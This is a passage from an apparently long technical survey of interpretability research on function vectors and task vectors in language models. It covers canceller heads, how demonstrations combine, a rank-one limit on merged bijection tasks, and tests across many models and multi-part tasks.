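A larger, 2.8-billion-parameter HAPAX model went from 28.8% to 86.7% on film reviews when the researchers excluded the answer from the demonstrations. The gain probably reflects the model's tendency to avoid repetition more than its skill at judging reviews. The linguistic and capitals tasks allow a fairer comparison because their right answers rarely appear in the demonstrations anyway.

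The two models also learned these tasks at similar times. In two more pairs of runs, accuracy with the answer excluded stayed below 3% until step 3,000 and then rose in both kinds of model. Function-vector heads developed under HAPAX too, and disabling them again did more damage than disabling induction heads. Models therefore do not need the sudden appearance of many strong induction heads to answer abstractive prompts, which counts against a strong version of the stepping-stone idea.

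A weaker version is still possible because HAPAX reduced copying without eliminating it. Şahin and colleagues also trained a stricter variant that ignored near-repeats, such as the same word with and without a leading space. It scored 10.9% over all tasks in the ordinary condition, although it matched the standard model on capitals (29.1%). The stricter rule excluded more than half of the training tokens, so the lower scores could come from the loss of copying or of useful training.

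### Heads that suppress the right answer

Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, looked at each selected head's contribution separately and found that some heads push against the correct answer, which can be hidden when the heads' outputs are added together. Wang calls these heads cancellers and the helpful ones writers.

The main tasks used rules about pairs of digits. A prompt might read "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,", where the answer is A if the two numbers add up to more than 7. One family of rules relied on comparisons like this, and the other on whether the sum was divisible by a certain number. Wang tested three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters on both families.

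Unlike Todd and colleagues, Wang started from heads whose direct contribution to the answer, positive or negative, was large or depended on the labels in the demonstrations. Wang then changed the demonstrated rule to find which way each head pushed. Across the six combinations of model and rule family, this identified 54 writers and 27 cancellers, with some heads counted in two tasks. Wang did not check how many cancellers Todd and colleagues' procedure would have selected.

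Removing the cancellers' outputs raised accuracy in all six combinations, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The largest gain was in the 410-million-parameter model, whose accuracy on the comparison rules rose from 54.6% to 61.4%, or 34 more correct answers out of 500. Removing the writers lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 23.4 points.

In the same model, removing the writers reduced the correct label's advantage over the wrong one by 0.25 nats, and removing the cancellers increased it by 0.29 nats. Removing both groups left the advantage almost unchanged, so a researcher who had only disabled all these heads together might have concluded that they had no effect.

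The accuracy gains are less convincing than the opposite effects of the two groups. Most of the rules are false for most pairs, so if the digits and rules are evenly distributed, a model that always gives the label for "false" would be right about 61% of the time on the comparison rules and 71% on the divisibility rules. None of the three models beat those figures before the intervention, so part of the gain could come from a shift towards the more common label. Replacing the writers' outputs with their averages, instead of removing them, even raised accuracy on the divisibility rules.

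Wang also tested the groups of heads from the smallest model on word mappings. Removing the cancellers slightly increased the correct capital's score, so they were still suppressing it. On antonyms, removing the cancellers identified on the comparison rules lowered the correct answer's score by 1.56, so these heads normally support it. A head can therefore act as a canceller in one task and be useful in another.

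### How single demonstrations add up

A function vector is normally an average over many prompts, which hides what each demonstration contributed. A sparse autoencoder can be used to look inside a single prompt. It is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits for Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Google's Gemma 1 2B. They found some detecting features, which become active where a demonstration completes a task, and some executing features, which become active where the model is about to carry it out. Adding an executing feature to a prompt without demonstrations could induce the task. The detecting features influence the executing ones partly through attention, which is consistent with information moving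 from the demonstrations to the last separator.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, measured how the contributions of separate demonstrations combine. They computed a function vector for each individual prompt, then blocked attention so that the last separator could receive information from only one demonstration and the query. This gave a smaller vector v(i) for each demonstration i. They tested whether the full vector was close to a weighted sum:

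v ≈ w(1)·v(1) + w(2)·v(2) + … + w(n)·v(n)

The sum closely matched the real vector on Gemma-2 2B, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. Adding the reconstructed vector to a prompt without demonstrations preserved most of the real vector's effect. An attention head's output is always a weighted sum of what it receives, but the weights depend on the whole prompt. Here the same weights, one for each position in the list, were used for many prompts, so a good fit was not guaranteed.

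In prompts such as "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo", every pair points to the same rule. The function-vector heads mainly attended more to later pairs, and it was hard to tell whether a pair's content mattered. Wang and colleagues therefore mixed in pairs that fit more than one rule.

| Task | Ambiguous pair | Other rule it fits | Unambiguous pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past | let → let | copying | make → made |
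| English to French | menu → menu | copying | soldier → soldat |
| Capitalise | Jupiter → Jupiter | copying | indigo → Indigo |
| English to Japanese | university → 大学 | English to Chinese | onion → 玉ねぎ |

The pairs "make → made" and "let → let" are both correct examples of the past tense, but "let → let" reveals less about the rule. Swapping one for the other leaves the format and position unchanged, so if a head gives "make → made" more attention, the difference must come from the content of the pair. The researchers used two ambiguous pairs like "let → let" for each unambiguous one and varied their order, so that recency could not explain the result.

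One set of past-tense prompts had ten demonstrations, three of them unambiguous. In the intact model, these three received 61% of the heads' attention to the demonstrations. When the researchers prevented the demonstrations from exchanging information, that fell to 32%, hardly more than an equal share. A verb like "let" is uninformative only in comparison with the other pairs, so it makes sense that the preference for unambiguous pairs grew when later demonstrations could draw on earlier ones. On ordinary tasks, however, the same exchange of information mostly made attention more even across positions.

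The exchange could improve the function vector in two ways: by changing which demonstrations the heads attend to (routing), or by changing the information that each demonstration supplies (content). Wang and colleagues extracted vectors with all four combinations of altered and unaltered routing and content. With F as the vector's accuracy, 1 for the intact model and 0 for the blocked one, the credit due to routing is

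½[F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½[F(1,1) − F(0,1)]

where the first number in each bracket stands for routing and the second for content. Suppose the accuracy is 40% with neither, 55% with routing alone, 45% with content alone and 65% with both. Routing then gets 17.5 of the 25 points gained and content gets 7.5. In the actual results for Gemma-2 and Llama 3 models, routing usually contributed more and was more consistently helpful. Changes in content sometimes made the vector worse.

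Most of the information that guided attention towards the unambiguous pairs came from the demonstrations. Replacing the query in the run that determined the last separator's attention generally reduced the heads' overall attention to the demonstrations. Replacing the demonstrations in that run instead shifted attention from the unambiguous pairs to the ambiguous ones, and usually degraded the function vector more. Capitalisation was the exception, because there the query had more influence on which pairs the heads attended to most.

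These heads mostly favoured examples that identified the rule, whether or not they resembled the query. Many theories of in-context learning in simplified transformers instead assume that a model gives more weight to examples whose inputs resemble the query. The additive pattern applies only to how the function vector forms. Later layers can still combine the evidence in other ways, for instance by settling on one rule when the demonstrations support two.

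## Bijection tasks and the limits of one vector, 2025 to 2026

Wang, Wang and colleagues found that a function vector is close to a weighted sum of the separate demonstrations' contributions. Dong and colleagues had already gone further in June 2025, conjecturing that such a sum itself works like a demonstration, so a task vector extracted from ten pairs gives the model about as much information as one made-up pair. If so, a vector should fail on any rule that a single pair cannot convey. They designed the bijection tasks to test this.

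The preprint's Linear Combination Conjecture describes the made-up demonstration as a weighted sum of the real ones. Dong and colleagues renamed the conjecture "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations" in the version they presented at ICLR 2026, whose abstract describes the single demonstration as "distilled" from the originals. The new wording doesn't specify how the distilling works, which makes the conjecture harder to refute. The predicted failure is the same under both wordings, because it depends only on there being one demonstration.

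### Merged mappings

In mathematics, a bijection is any mapping that gives each input its own output and leaves no output unused, such as turning lowercase letters into capitals. Dong and colleagues use the word only for mappings merged with their inverses. These are involutions, meaning that applying one twice returns the original input. Vectors do well on many one-way bijections, but later work sometimes describes the limit as if it applied to all bijections.

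The suite has 33 tasks: 4 on knowledge, 6 algorithmic, 6 on translation, 9 linguistic and 8 bijections. It includes all 18 of Hendel and colleagues' tasks. Seven of the additions are one-way tasks, such as English to Italian, past to present and plural to singular, so that each direction of a relation can be tested separately before the two are merged. The eight bijections are the merged tasks, which swap the case of a letter, translate between English and one of three other languages, or switch between two forms of a word. The suite uses countries and capitals in one direction only, though they would make a natural ninth bijection.

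### Why one demonstration has rank one

The theory concerns a simplified transformer with linear attention, which uses raw matching scores. An ordinary attention head converts these scores into positive weights that add up to one. In each task, the input x is a list of numbers and the output is y = Wx, where the matrix W changes from prompt to prompt. The model has to infer W from the demonstrations.

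Leaving aside scaling, one layer of linear attention answers a query q with

ŷ = y(1)(x(1)·q) + … + y(n)(x(n)·q) = YXᵀq

Here X and Y hold the demonstrated inputs and outputs as columns. The layer sums the demonstrated outputs, weighting each in proportion to how well its input matches the query, which amounts to using YXᵀ as an estimate of W. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its outputs can point. Each demonstration contributes a rank-one matrix, and the sum of several can have a higher rank.

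Prompts with arrows have a third token between each input and output. Dong and colleagues looked for critical points of training, which are settings of the weights where the loss has zero slope. At the ones they found, the first layer gathers a weighted sum of the demonstrations at the arrows. If β is the list of weights for the last arrow, the hidden state there holds a blended input Xβ and a blended output Yβ. This is the task vector. When an experimenter moves it into a prompt that contains only a query, the next layer has a single demonstration to work with, and its estimate of W becomes

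W′ = Yβ(Xβ)ᵀ

If every real pair obeys y = Wx, the blended pair is also a correct example, because Yβ = W(Xβ). But W′ has rank one, so its output for any query q is Yβ multiplied by the number (Xβ)·q. The query therefore affects only the output's length and sign.

A merged task needs a matrix that sends x to y and also sends y back to x. Suppose a rank-one matrix W does both, and neither vector is zero:

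1. All outputs of W lie on one line. Both y = Wx and x = Wy are outputs, so y = cx for some number c.
2. Applying W to both sides of y = cx gives Wy = cWx, which means x = cy.
3. Substituting y = cx gives x = c²x, so c is 1 or −1.

Hence y = x or y = −x. Both cases are possible, because the matrix xxᵀ/|x|² leaves x unchanged and its negative maps x to −x.

A two-dimensional example shows what goes wrong. Let "a" be (1, 0) and "A" be (0, 1), and let the demonstrations be a → A and A → a. The table compares keeping the two demonstrations separate with two ways of blending them into one.

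| Demonstrations | Answer to "a" | Answer to "A" |
|---|---|---|
| Kept separate | (0, 1), which is "A" | (1, 0), which is "a" |
| Blended with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | (0.25, 0.25), a tie | (0.25, 0.25), a tie |
| Blended with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | (0.21, 0.49), closer to "A" | (0.09, 0.21), closer to "A" |

In the last row, Xβ is (0.7, 0.3) and Yβ is (0.3, 0.7). The answer to "a" is therefore 0.7 × (0.3, 0.7), and the answer to "A" is 0.3 × (0.3, 0.7). Both answers point in the same direction, so only one is right. Accuracy would be 50% on an evenly mixed test.

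A point of zero slope is not necessarily where training ends, so Dong and colleagues also trained small linear transformers with up to three layers. For this test they used only tasks in which W had rank one, where a single demonstration is most likely to be enough. An injected vector performed about as well as one real demonstration.

The vectors did not lower the error in ordinary training. They became useful when the researchers randomly dropped tokens during training, because the arrows then held a backup copy of information that might be lost. This may help explain why Yang, Lin and colleagues found no sign of a task vector at the separators in their tiny transformers, although their models also used a different kind of attention.

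### Swapping case, language and tense in Llama-7B

Dong and colleagues then tested the prediction on Llama-7B using Hendel and colleagues' procedure, extracting each vector from a prompt with ten demonstrations. They reported accuracy at the best-performing layer, which favours the vector.

| Pair | First to second, vector | Second to first, vector | Merged, demonstrations | Merged, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
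| Lowercase and uppercase | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| English and French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| English and Italian | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| English and Spanish | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Present and gerund | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Present and past | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Present and participle (go, gone) | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Singular and plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
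| Copying a letter | – | – | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.83 | 0.73 |

Case swapping shows the clearest contrast between demonstrations and a single vector. With demonstrations the model made no mistakes, and a vector worked for either direction alone, but the vector for the merged task scored 0.55. Dong and colleagues report that the patched model gave the right letter but did not reliably give the right case, as in the two-dimensional example. Copying and antonyms, which they identify with y = x and y = −x, were the only tasks on which the vector scored close to the demonstrations.

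The present–past task is much weaker evidence. With demonstrations, Llama-7B scored 0.98 and 0.99 on the separate directions. If it had kept that accuracy on the merged task but chosen the direction at random, it would have scored about 0.49, and it actually scored 0.52. The demonstrations hardly conveyed the two-way rule, so there was little for a vector to carry. The present–gerund and singular–plural tasks are more informative because the model scored clearly above this random-direction baseline with demonstrations but not with the vector.

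The vector's score of 0.33 on present and past is also too low for the simplest version of the theory to explain. A vector that always turned verbs into the past, with the 0.91 accuracy it achieved separately, would have scored about 0.45. Some of the errors must therefore involve more than the direction of the mapping. Sorting the wrong answers into repeated queries, other forms of the same verb and unrelated words would help explain them, because each type would point to a different fault.

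Merged tasks also need stricter separation between demonstrations and queries. If the query is "go" and the demonstrations include "went → go", the prompt contains the answer even when "go → went" is left out. In *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't*, Jhingran (2026) used one-way tasks from this suite to train a small network, and found that with ordinary random splits, 55–79% of one direction's test pairs would appear reversed in the other direction's training data. Jhingran therefore kept both directions of each word pair in the same split. In a few-shot prompt, a leaked reverse pair could help the model with demonstrations but not the patched model, whose prompt has none, which would exaggerate the gap between them.

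### Does the rank argument explain the failure?

The theorem covers linear attention, whereas Llama has ordinary attention and nonlinear feed-forward blocks. A rank-one mapping cannot literally describe what Llama does with a vector. Its outputs all lie on one line, so a decoder that picks the best-matching token could choose only two different letters, one for each direction along it. But with the vector for capitalisation, Llama-7B answered 91% of the queries correctly across a 26-letter alphabet.

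The proposition avoids this difficulty because it applies to only one pair at a time. A rank-one matrix that sends "a" to "A" always exists, but if the letters point in independent directions, no rank-one matrix can capitalise or copy the whole alphabet. Taken literally, the theory therefore predicts failure on most of the one-way tasks too.

The proposition also requires exact outputs, but a decoder only has to score the right token highest. In the two-dimensional example, blending the demonstrations with weights 1 and −1 maps "a" to (−1, 1) and "A" to (1, −1). Each output is closer to the other letter than to its own, so a rank-one matrix can swap this pair. Failure therefore depends on the blend as well as the rank. Ordinary attention gives only positive weights, which may make blends that fail more likely, although later parts of a head can change signs.

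A looser version of the conjecture still seems to hold in Llama, namely that the vector has roughly the effect of one demonstration on a model that already knows the letters. The pair a → A suggests capitalising but not that capitals should become lowercase, whereas one example of copying, or of a word and its opposite, conveys the whole rule. This reading accounts for both the failure and the two exceptions without assuming that Llama's computation has rank one. It is an inference from the results, and comparing individual errors would test it. If it is right, patched models and models given one real demonstration should tend to fail on the same queries and in the same way.

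The dummy query is another possible explanation. The extraction prompt ends in a letter that is itself uppercase or lowercase. If that letter is "D", the state at the final arrow may already encode the instruction to produce lowercase, because the correct next output is "d". The vector would then work for uppercase queries and fail for lowercase ones, again giving about 50%. To check this, researchers could score the vector separately for queries that match the case of the dummy and queries that don't. A large difference would mean that the state already encoded one direction at extraction. If the vector instead blends demonstrations in both directions, the difference should be small.

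Results on nonlinearity are mixed. Yang et al. (2026), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, trained task vectors directly instead of extracting them and found that later layers transform them largely linearly. Vectors added early rotate towards directions relevant to the task, while those added late mostly change in length. This partly supports treating the vector itself as linear. But the rank argument is about the path from query to answer, which can still be nonlinear.

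Dong and colleagues also examined saliency maps, which combine each attention weight with its effect on the prediction error. The maps indicated that, as the theory predicted, a practical language model first combined information from each input and its output, then took a weighted sum across demonstrations just before the best layer for injection. The predicted weights were close to the observed ones. These results are much stronger evidence about how the vector forms than about what later layers can do with it.

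The theory also explains some of the words that task vectors decode to. If a task vector is partly a blend of demonstrated outputs, decoding it should produce words of the output type, as happened with GPT-J's gerund vector. The theory explains descriptive words such as LLaMA 13B's "alphabet" and "preceding" less well, because a weighted sum of the demonstrations alone would not produce them.

### Antonyms

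In the rank argument, the success on antonyms comes from vectors that point in opposite directions, as if "sad" were the negative of "happy". This seems doubtful for a language model, because opposites occur in similar sentences, and their word vectors, when trained on context, are often close together.

A simpler explanation is that "give the opposite" is a familiar rule that works unchanged in both directions, so the model can apply it without identifying whether "happy" belongs to the first or the second column. Swapping the case or tense requires identifying the column, because "go" and "went" need different operations.

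Measuring the angle between the hidden states of antonyms at the injection layer would test the geometric explanation directly. If y = −x approximately holds, the angle should be close to 180 degrees, at least after subtracting the component that all adjectives share. Testing the competing explanation requires symmetric relations that do not involve opposition, such as a list of married couples. Success on these relations would favour symmetry over opposite vectors as the explanation. Testing an unfamiliar symmetric rule, such as a reversible cipher, would show how much familiarity matters.

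Jhingran's experiments are indirect evidence against the geometric account, though on GPT-2 rather than Llama. If antonyms were negatives of each other, a small network that reads the query's hidden state should be able to learn to reverse it. Jhingran's network reached only 0.30 on new antonym pairs in GPT-2 Large, compared with 0.70 for the same model with ten demonstrations. But the task had only 160 pairs, so a shortage of training examples may also have contributed to the low score.

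### Injecting several vectors

If one vector amounts to one demonstration, several vectors should convey more. Dong and colleagues therefore put a task vector at every arrow in prompts with a few demonstrations, instead of only at the last arrow. A prompt with four demonstrations has five arrows, counting the one after the query, so it needs five vectors. Each vector comes from a separate prompt with ten demonstrations of the same task.

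The table gives Llama-13B's average accuracy in percent. The last two columns combine vectors with the four demonstrations in the prompt.

| Category | No help | One vector alone | One demonstration | Four demonstrations | Four, with one vector | Four, with five vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 6.9 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 84.8 | 88.7 | 89.6 |
| Algorithmic | 15.6 | 86.2 | 73.7 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 91.0 |
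| Translation | 7.0 | 73.5 | 57.8 | 83.3 | 86.3 | 87.2 |
| Linguistic | 12.4 | 85.2 | 56.2 | 88.9 | 92.8 | 92.4 |
| Bijection | 8.3 | 50.7 | 44.8 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 72.5 |

Comparing one vector with one demonstration is perhaps the most direct check on the conjecture. On knowledge tasks the two are almost equal. On bijections the vector does somewhat better in Llama-13B, and in Pythia-12B the scores are 42.3 and 41.9. But on linguistic tasks the vector beats one demonstration by 29 points and does about as well as three demonstrations.

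This gap could arise because the vector resembles an unusually good demonstration, which is one way to read "representative" in the conjecture. A blend of ten pairs would not depend on an ambiguous one such as "put → put". The vector might also hold more information than any one demonstration can. Testing many single demonstrations for each task and comparing the best with the vector would distinguish these possibilities. If even the best one performed much worse than the vector, the word "single" in the conjecture would be hard to defend.

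The bijection average may slightly overstate the vector's performance. The paper's overall averages are correct only if this category has nine tasks, but the task list shows eight. If the ninth is copying, which was also in the Llama-7B test, the vector's average on the other eight would be lower than 50.7.

With four demonstrations in the prompt, using several vectors raised bijection accuracy by 2.1 points in Llama-13B and 0.9 in Pythia-12B, gains about as large as the variation between repeated trials. Still, the bijection score rose in all eight comparisons (one to four demonstrations in each model), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gain in Llama-13B was usually smaller for the other categories, and translation and linguistic scores sometimes fell.

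In Dong and colleagues' linear analysis, every arrow contributes equally to the answer, which would have suggested a larger benefit. They attribute the modest benefit to the final arrow being the only one that can gather information from the whole prompt. Hendel and colleagues' conflicting-task experiment had already indicated that models rely mainly on the final arrow.

This experiment doesn't show that several vectors can do what one cannot. The prompts still contained real demonstrations, and a prompt without them has only one arrow to replace. The five vectors also drew on fifty demonstrations in total, while the single vector drew on ten. Putting the same vector at every arrow would show whether the extra information matters. Replacing the words in the demonstrations with meaningless placeholders would show whether the vectors can convey a two-way rule on their own. Tikhonov and colleagues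 also concluded that one vector is not enough for some tasks, but their tasks had several parts.

### Updates that depend on the query

Another response to the limit is to let the intervention vary with the query, so that "a" and "A" receive different updates. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, did this with a linear map. They recorded the final hidden state h for many queries without demonstrations, then measured how far demonstrations shifted each one. A regression gave the matrix M that best predicts the shift, and the update for a new query is

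v = Mh

In the two-dimensional example, M could turn "a" into "A" by adding (−1, 1) and turn "A" into "a" by adding (1, −1). No single fixed vector can equal both updates. Across eight classification datasets and five models, this method raised average accuracy by 9.2% over earlier task-vector methods. But classification has a small, fixed set of answers, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method swaps words.

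*Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* identifies something that a fixed vector omits from the effect of demonstrations. For any attention head and any query,

u = w·u′ + b

where u is the head's output with demonstrations and u′ is its output when it cannot attend to them. The number w is the share of attention that remains on other tokens, and b is what the head brings in from the demonstrations. If a head gives 70% of its attention to the demonstrations, w is 0.3, so the rest of its output shrinks to less than a third. Adding a vector can supply b but cannot shrink u′.

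The identity is exact for each query and does not assume linear attention. To use it without demonstrations, the researchers average w and b over example queries and apply the averages to new ones. The update still depends on the query because w multiplies the head's current output. They tested four models on eight tasks, and their method had the best overall results of those compared, although the older vectors already recovered much of the benefit on word mappings and capitalisation.

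None of those eight tasks was merged. On case swapping, averaging could bring back the original problem. If b differs between lowercase and uppercase queries, its average would again mix two directions. Storing a separate average for each kind of query would show whether this happens.

Jhingran used a more flexible update, in which a small trained network reads the query's hidden state and a summary of ten demonstrations, then produces a vector to add halfway through GPT-2. Jhingran compared this method with a fixed vector trained separately for each task. These are some of the accuracies for GPT-2 Large on pairs that were not in the training data.

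| Task | Ten demonstrations | Trained fixed vector | Query-dependent update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to gerund | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Present to past | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Past to present | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Plural to singular | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Singular to plural | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Antonyms | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

The query-dependent update beat the fixed vector on seven of nine tasks. The largest gap between the update and prompting was on the past-to-present task, where GPT-2 Large could evidently produce the right form but rarely did when prompted with ten demonstrations. This comparison is uneven because the network trained on many labelled pairs, while the prompt contained ten.

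When Jhingran gave the network a summary of demonstrations from the wrong task, accuracy fell to 0.06 or less on the four tasks checked, so the update depended on the demonstrations. However, accuracy was close to zero on a task left out of training. The summary helped the network select among operations it had learned in training, but not construct a new one.

Jhingran attributes these results to the rank limit and calls inflection and translation bijections. Both are bijections in the ordinary sense, but none of the nine tasks combines both directions. Vectors extracted from GPT-2 scored at most 0.10 on these tasks, whereas Llama-7B's vector scored 0.91 on present to past, so a general limit on one-way inflection cannot explain the low GPT-2 scores. The trained fixed vector scored 0.65 on the same task, so much of the loss in GPT-2 came from how the vector was obtained.

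*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) gives a separate theorem about the dimension of the space spanned by all of a model's task vectors. If this space has fewer dimensions than the best predictions for new tasks require, a model cannot learn those tasks accurately while its hidden states stay inside it. The theorem limits how much a collection of familiar tasks can help with an unfamiliar one, while the bijection argument limits what one vector can do on a single task, even a familiar one.

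The most useful experiment still missing is to train a fixed vector on case swapping itself. Because later layers are nonlinear, the same added vector can affect "a" and "A" differently, so nothing in the architecture obviously prevents a single vector from encoding "change the case". In *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026) added one trained vector to the tokens that introduce the answer and another to the rest of the prompt. Across five language models, their method outperformed 15 demonstrations on Hendel and colleagues' 18 tasks, all of them one-way. If a single trained vector swapped the case of unseen letters almost perfectly, the score of 0.55 would reflect a weakness in extracting vectors from prompts. If its accuracy stayed near 0.5 even with ample training, the limit would more likely come from using one fixed vector.

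## Larger suites, more models and multi-part tasks, 2024 to 2026

Hendel, Todd and their colleagues tested their vectors on models from 2023 or earlier, and most of their tasks had very short answers. Later studies tried other models, tasks and answer lengths. The vectors still worked in many of these settings but failed in others that look very similar.

### The same word mappings in more models

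In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) retested both kinds of vector on models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used 11 mappings from the 2023 suites: antonyms, past tenses, capitals, and translation between English and four other languages in both directions. For each combination of model and task, they divided the model's accuracy with a vector by its accuracy with five demonstrations. The table shows how many combinations passed a given fraction.

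| Vector | Half | Three quarters | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Da Silva and colleagues searched for the best settings across every layer, sums of 2 to 1,024 heads, and vector strengths from half to 64 times the original. They kept the highest score each time, which biases the results in the vectors' favor. Even so, in about a quarter of the combinations the function vector never reached half of the few-shot accuracy.

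Function vectors did worst at translating out of English, which had also been difficult in 2023. These tasks needed vectors summed from 64 or 128 heads, while most others did best with fewer. In one version of Mistral 7B, the vector for capitals had little effect until it combined 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant, helped function vectors on average but hurt task vectors. None of the design choices the researchers compared, including depth, number of heads and vocabulary, accounted for the failures.

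They concluded that both methods rest on flawed assumptions. The Mistral result is evidence against the assumption that a few heads carry the task, but it is weaker evidence against the existence of a task representation, because the vector worked once it included enough heads.

In *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave every attention head its own weight instead of selecting a subset of heads. They trained the weights on prompts with shuffled outputs, without changing the model. The task vector for each layer is the weighted sum of that layer's average head outputs. The method clearly outperformed function vectors on language tasks and also worked on numerical functions, where function vectors failed. Because the weights were trained on correct answers, the results show that the heads' outputs contain enough information for the task,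 but not that the model combines them in the same way.

### Three thousand tasks in one model

The retest used only short word mappings. Tikhonov and colleagues tested one model, Llama-3-8B, on a broader set of 3,096 tasks. They started from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with answers generated by an OpenAI model. A Qwen model kept the instructions that allowed at least 30 different inputs with checkable answers. It rejected "What is the largest city on this continent?", for example, because there are too few continents. Two Qwen models then wrote at least 30 input-output pairs for each remaining instruction.

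The prompts contained seven demonstrations, and each answer got separate marks out of 10 for format and for correctness. On a sample of 1,000 tasks, the average mark for correctness was below 3 even at the best layer, the 15th. Marks for instructions beginning with "convert", "classify" or "analyze" peaked clearly at that layer, while marks for those beginning with "edit" or "describe" were about the same at every layer. Marks for format were consistently higher than those for correctness, so the vector often conveyed what kind of answer to give but not how to find it.

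The examples below come from the two extremes. The vector did about as well as the demonstrations in the first three and no better than no help in the last two.

| Task | Input | With the vector | With seven demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a topic | World Cup football results | Sports | Sports |
| Put into the imperative | It's crucial to save water. | Save water. | Save water. |
| Translate into French | a sentence about a novel | a good translation | a good translation |
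| Categorise items by type | Banana, Pen, Shark | the same items, reordered several times | a type for each item |
| Label parts of speech | We love to travel in the summer. | the sentence unchanged | a label for each word |

Length alone can't explain the difference, because the French sentence is one of the longest answers. But once the model has written a few words of French, it can use its own output as a guide for how to continue. Categorising a list requires a new decision for every item, and a vector at the arrow has to influence all of them.

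The suite's size only partly makes up for its loose construction. Language models wrote the pairs and graded the answers, and the categories are based on the first word of each instruction, which is a poor guide to the rule. The largest named category, "Given", has 294 tasks. Tikhonov and colleagues presented the work at an ACL student workshop in July 2026, and its results still come from one model.

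### One answer, several vectors

To find out why vectors fail on complex tasks, Tikhonov and colleagues wrote descriptions of cars and had the language model turn each into a JSON record of the car's colour, city and model. The record for a red Rolls-Royce Cullinan in Sydney would be {"color":"red","city":"Sydney","model":"Cullinan"}.

They compared two interventions at layer 15. One used the usual task vector, placed at the arrow before the record. The other used a separate vector for each part of the record, taken from the matching position in the last demonstration. To predict the colour, for instance, it used the hidden state at the colon before "green" in the demonstration. The table gives the average probability of the correct next token over 100 descriptions.

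| Token to predict | No vector | One vector at the arrow | Vector from the matching position |
|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| the colour itself | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| the city itself | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| the model itself | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The vector at the arrow made almost no difference. The matching vectors helped everywhere, but the rows for field names are weaker evidence because those names are the same in every record, so the saved state might simply contain the word "color". The colours, cities and car models differ between the demonstration and the new description, so for these the saved state must have encoded what to look for, and the model must have found the answer in the new description.

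The methods also differ in how often they intervene, since one does so once and the other at every token. Putting the arrow's vector at each of those tokens would have separated the effect of the number of interventions from the effect of their content.

### Recognisable everywhere, transferable in one place

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, asked when a usable task representation appears in a prompt. They tested Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on 14 short tasks, with prompts in which "Q:" introduced each input and "A:" each output. At each kind of formatting token, they looked for two things:

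1. Whether a simple linear classifier could tell from the hidden state which of the 14 tasks the prompt contained.
2. Whether moving the hidden state into the same place in a prompt without demonstrations made the model perform the task.

The classifier was almost perfect at every formatting token once the prompt contained a complete example. Transplanting states worked well only from the colon after "A", immediately before the answer. States from "Q", the colon after "Q", "A" and the line break had almost no effect on most tasks.

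The prompts' vocabulary might explain this result, as it might explain the 2023 clusters of task vectors. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the test on nine list tasks that used the same words, and accuracy remained high. Some of those tasks still differ in the length of their lists or answers. The fairest comparison is among the tasks of choosing the first, middle or last of five words, because only the rule differs.

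A hidden state can therefore identify a task without being able to make the model perform it. However, a state at "Q" that has no effect on its own may still contribute to the answer in combination with others.

On 12 of the 14 tasks, vectors taken at the colon before the answer restored more accuracy when they came from longer prompts, roughly in step with the models' accuracy when given the demonstrations. The exceptions were two counting tasks. In one, the answer to "snake, gold, indigo" is "two" because the list has two colours. With 32 demonstrations, the models had clearly improved at counting, but the vector recovered less than half of that accuracy. The same two tasks were hard to transfer in Qwen3 models. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which a single hidden state may not be able to trigger.

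They also tried longer answers. When a task asked for the first, middle and last of five words, the vector supported only the first. In mixed tasks, one prompt asks for several operations in order:

upper, Greece, artists → lower, Athens, artistes

Here the vector induced the first operation (antonym) and very little of the rest (capital, French). It did better when the same operation applied to all the words, or when the task was to reverse a list, though accuracy usually fell with each successive word. Li and colleagues call these representations "just-in-time" because the model seems to form each one shortly before using it, and only for the next part of the task. The car records fit this description, since the first useful state there was at the opening bracket, just before the first field name, rather than at the arrow.

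### Rules that take several examples to convey

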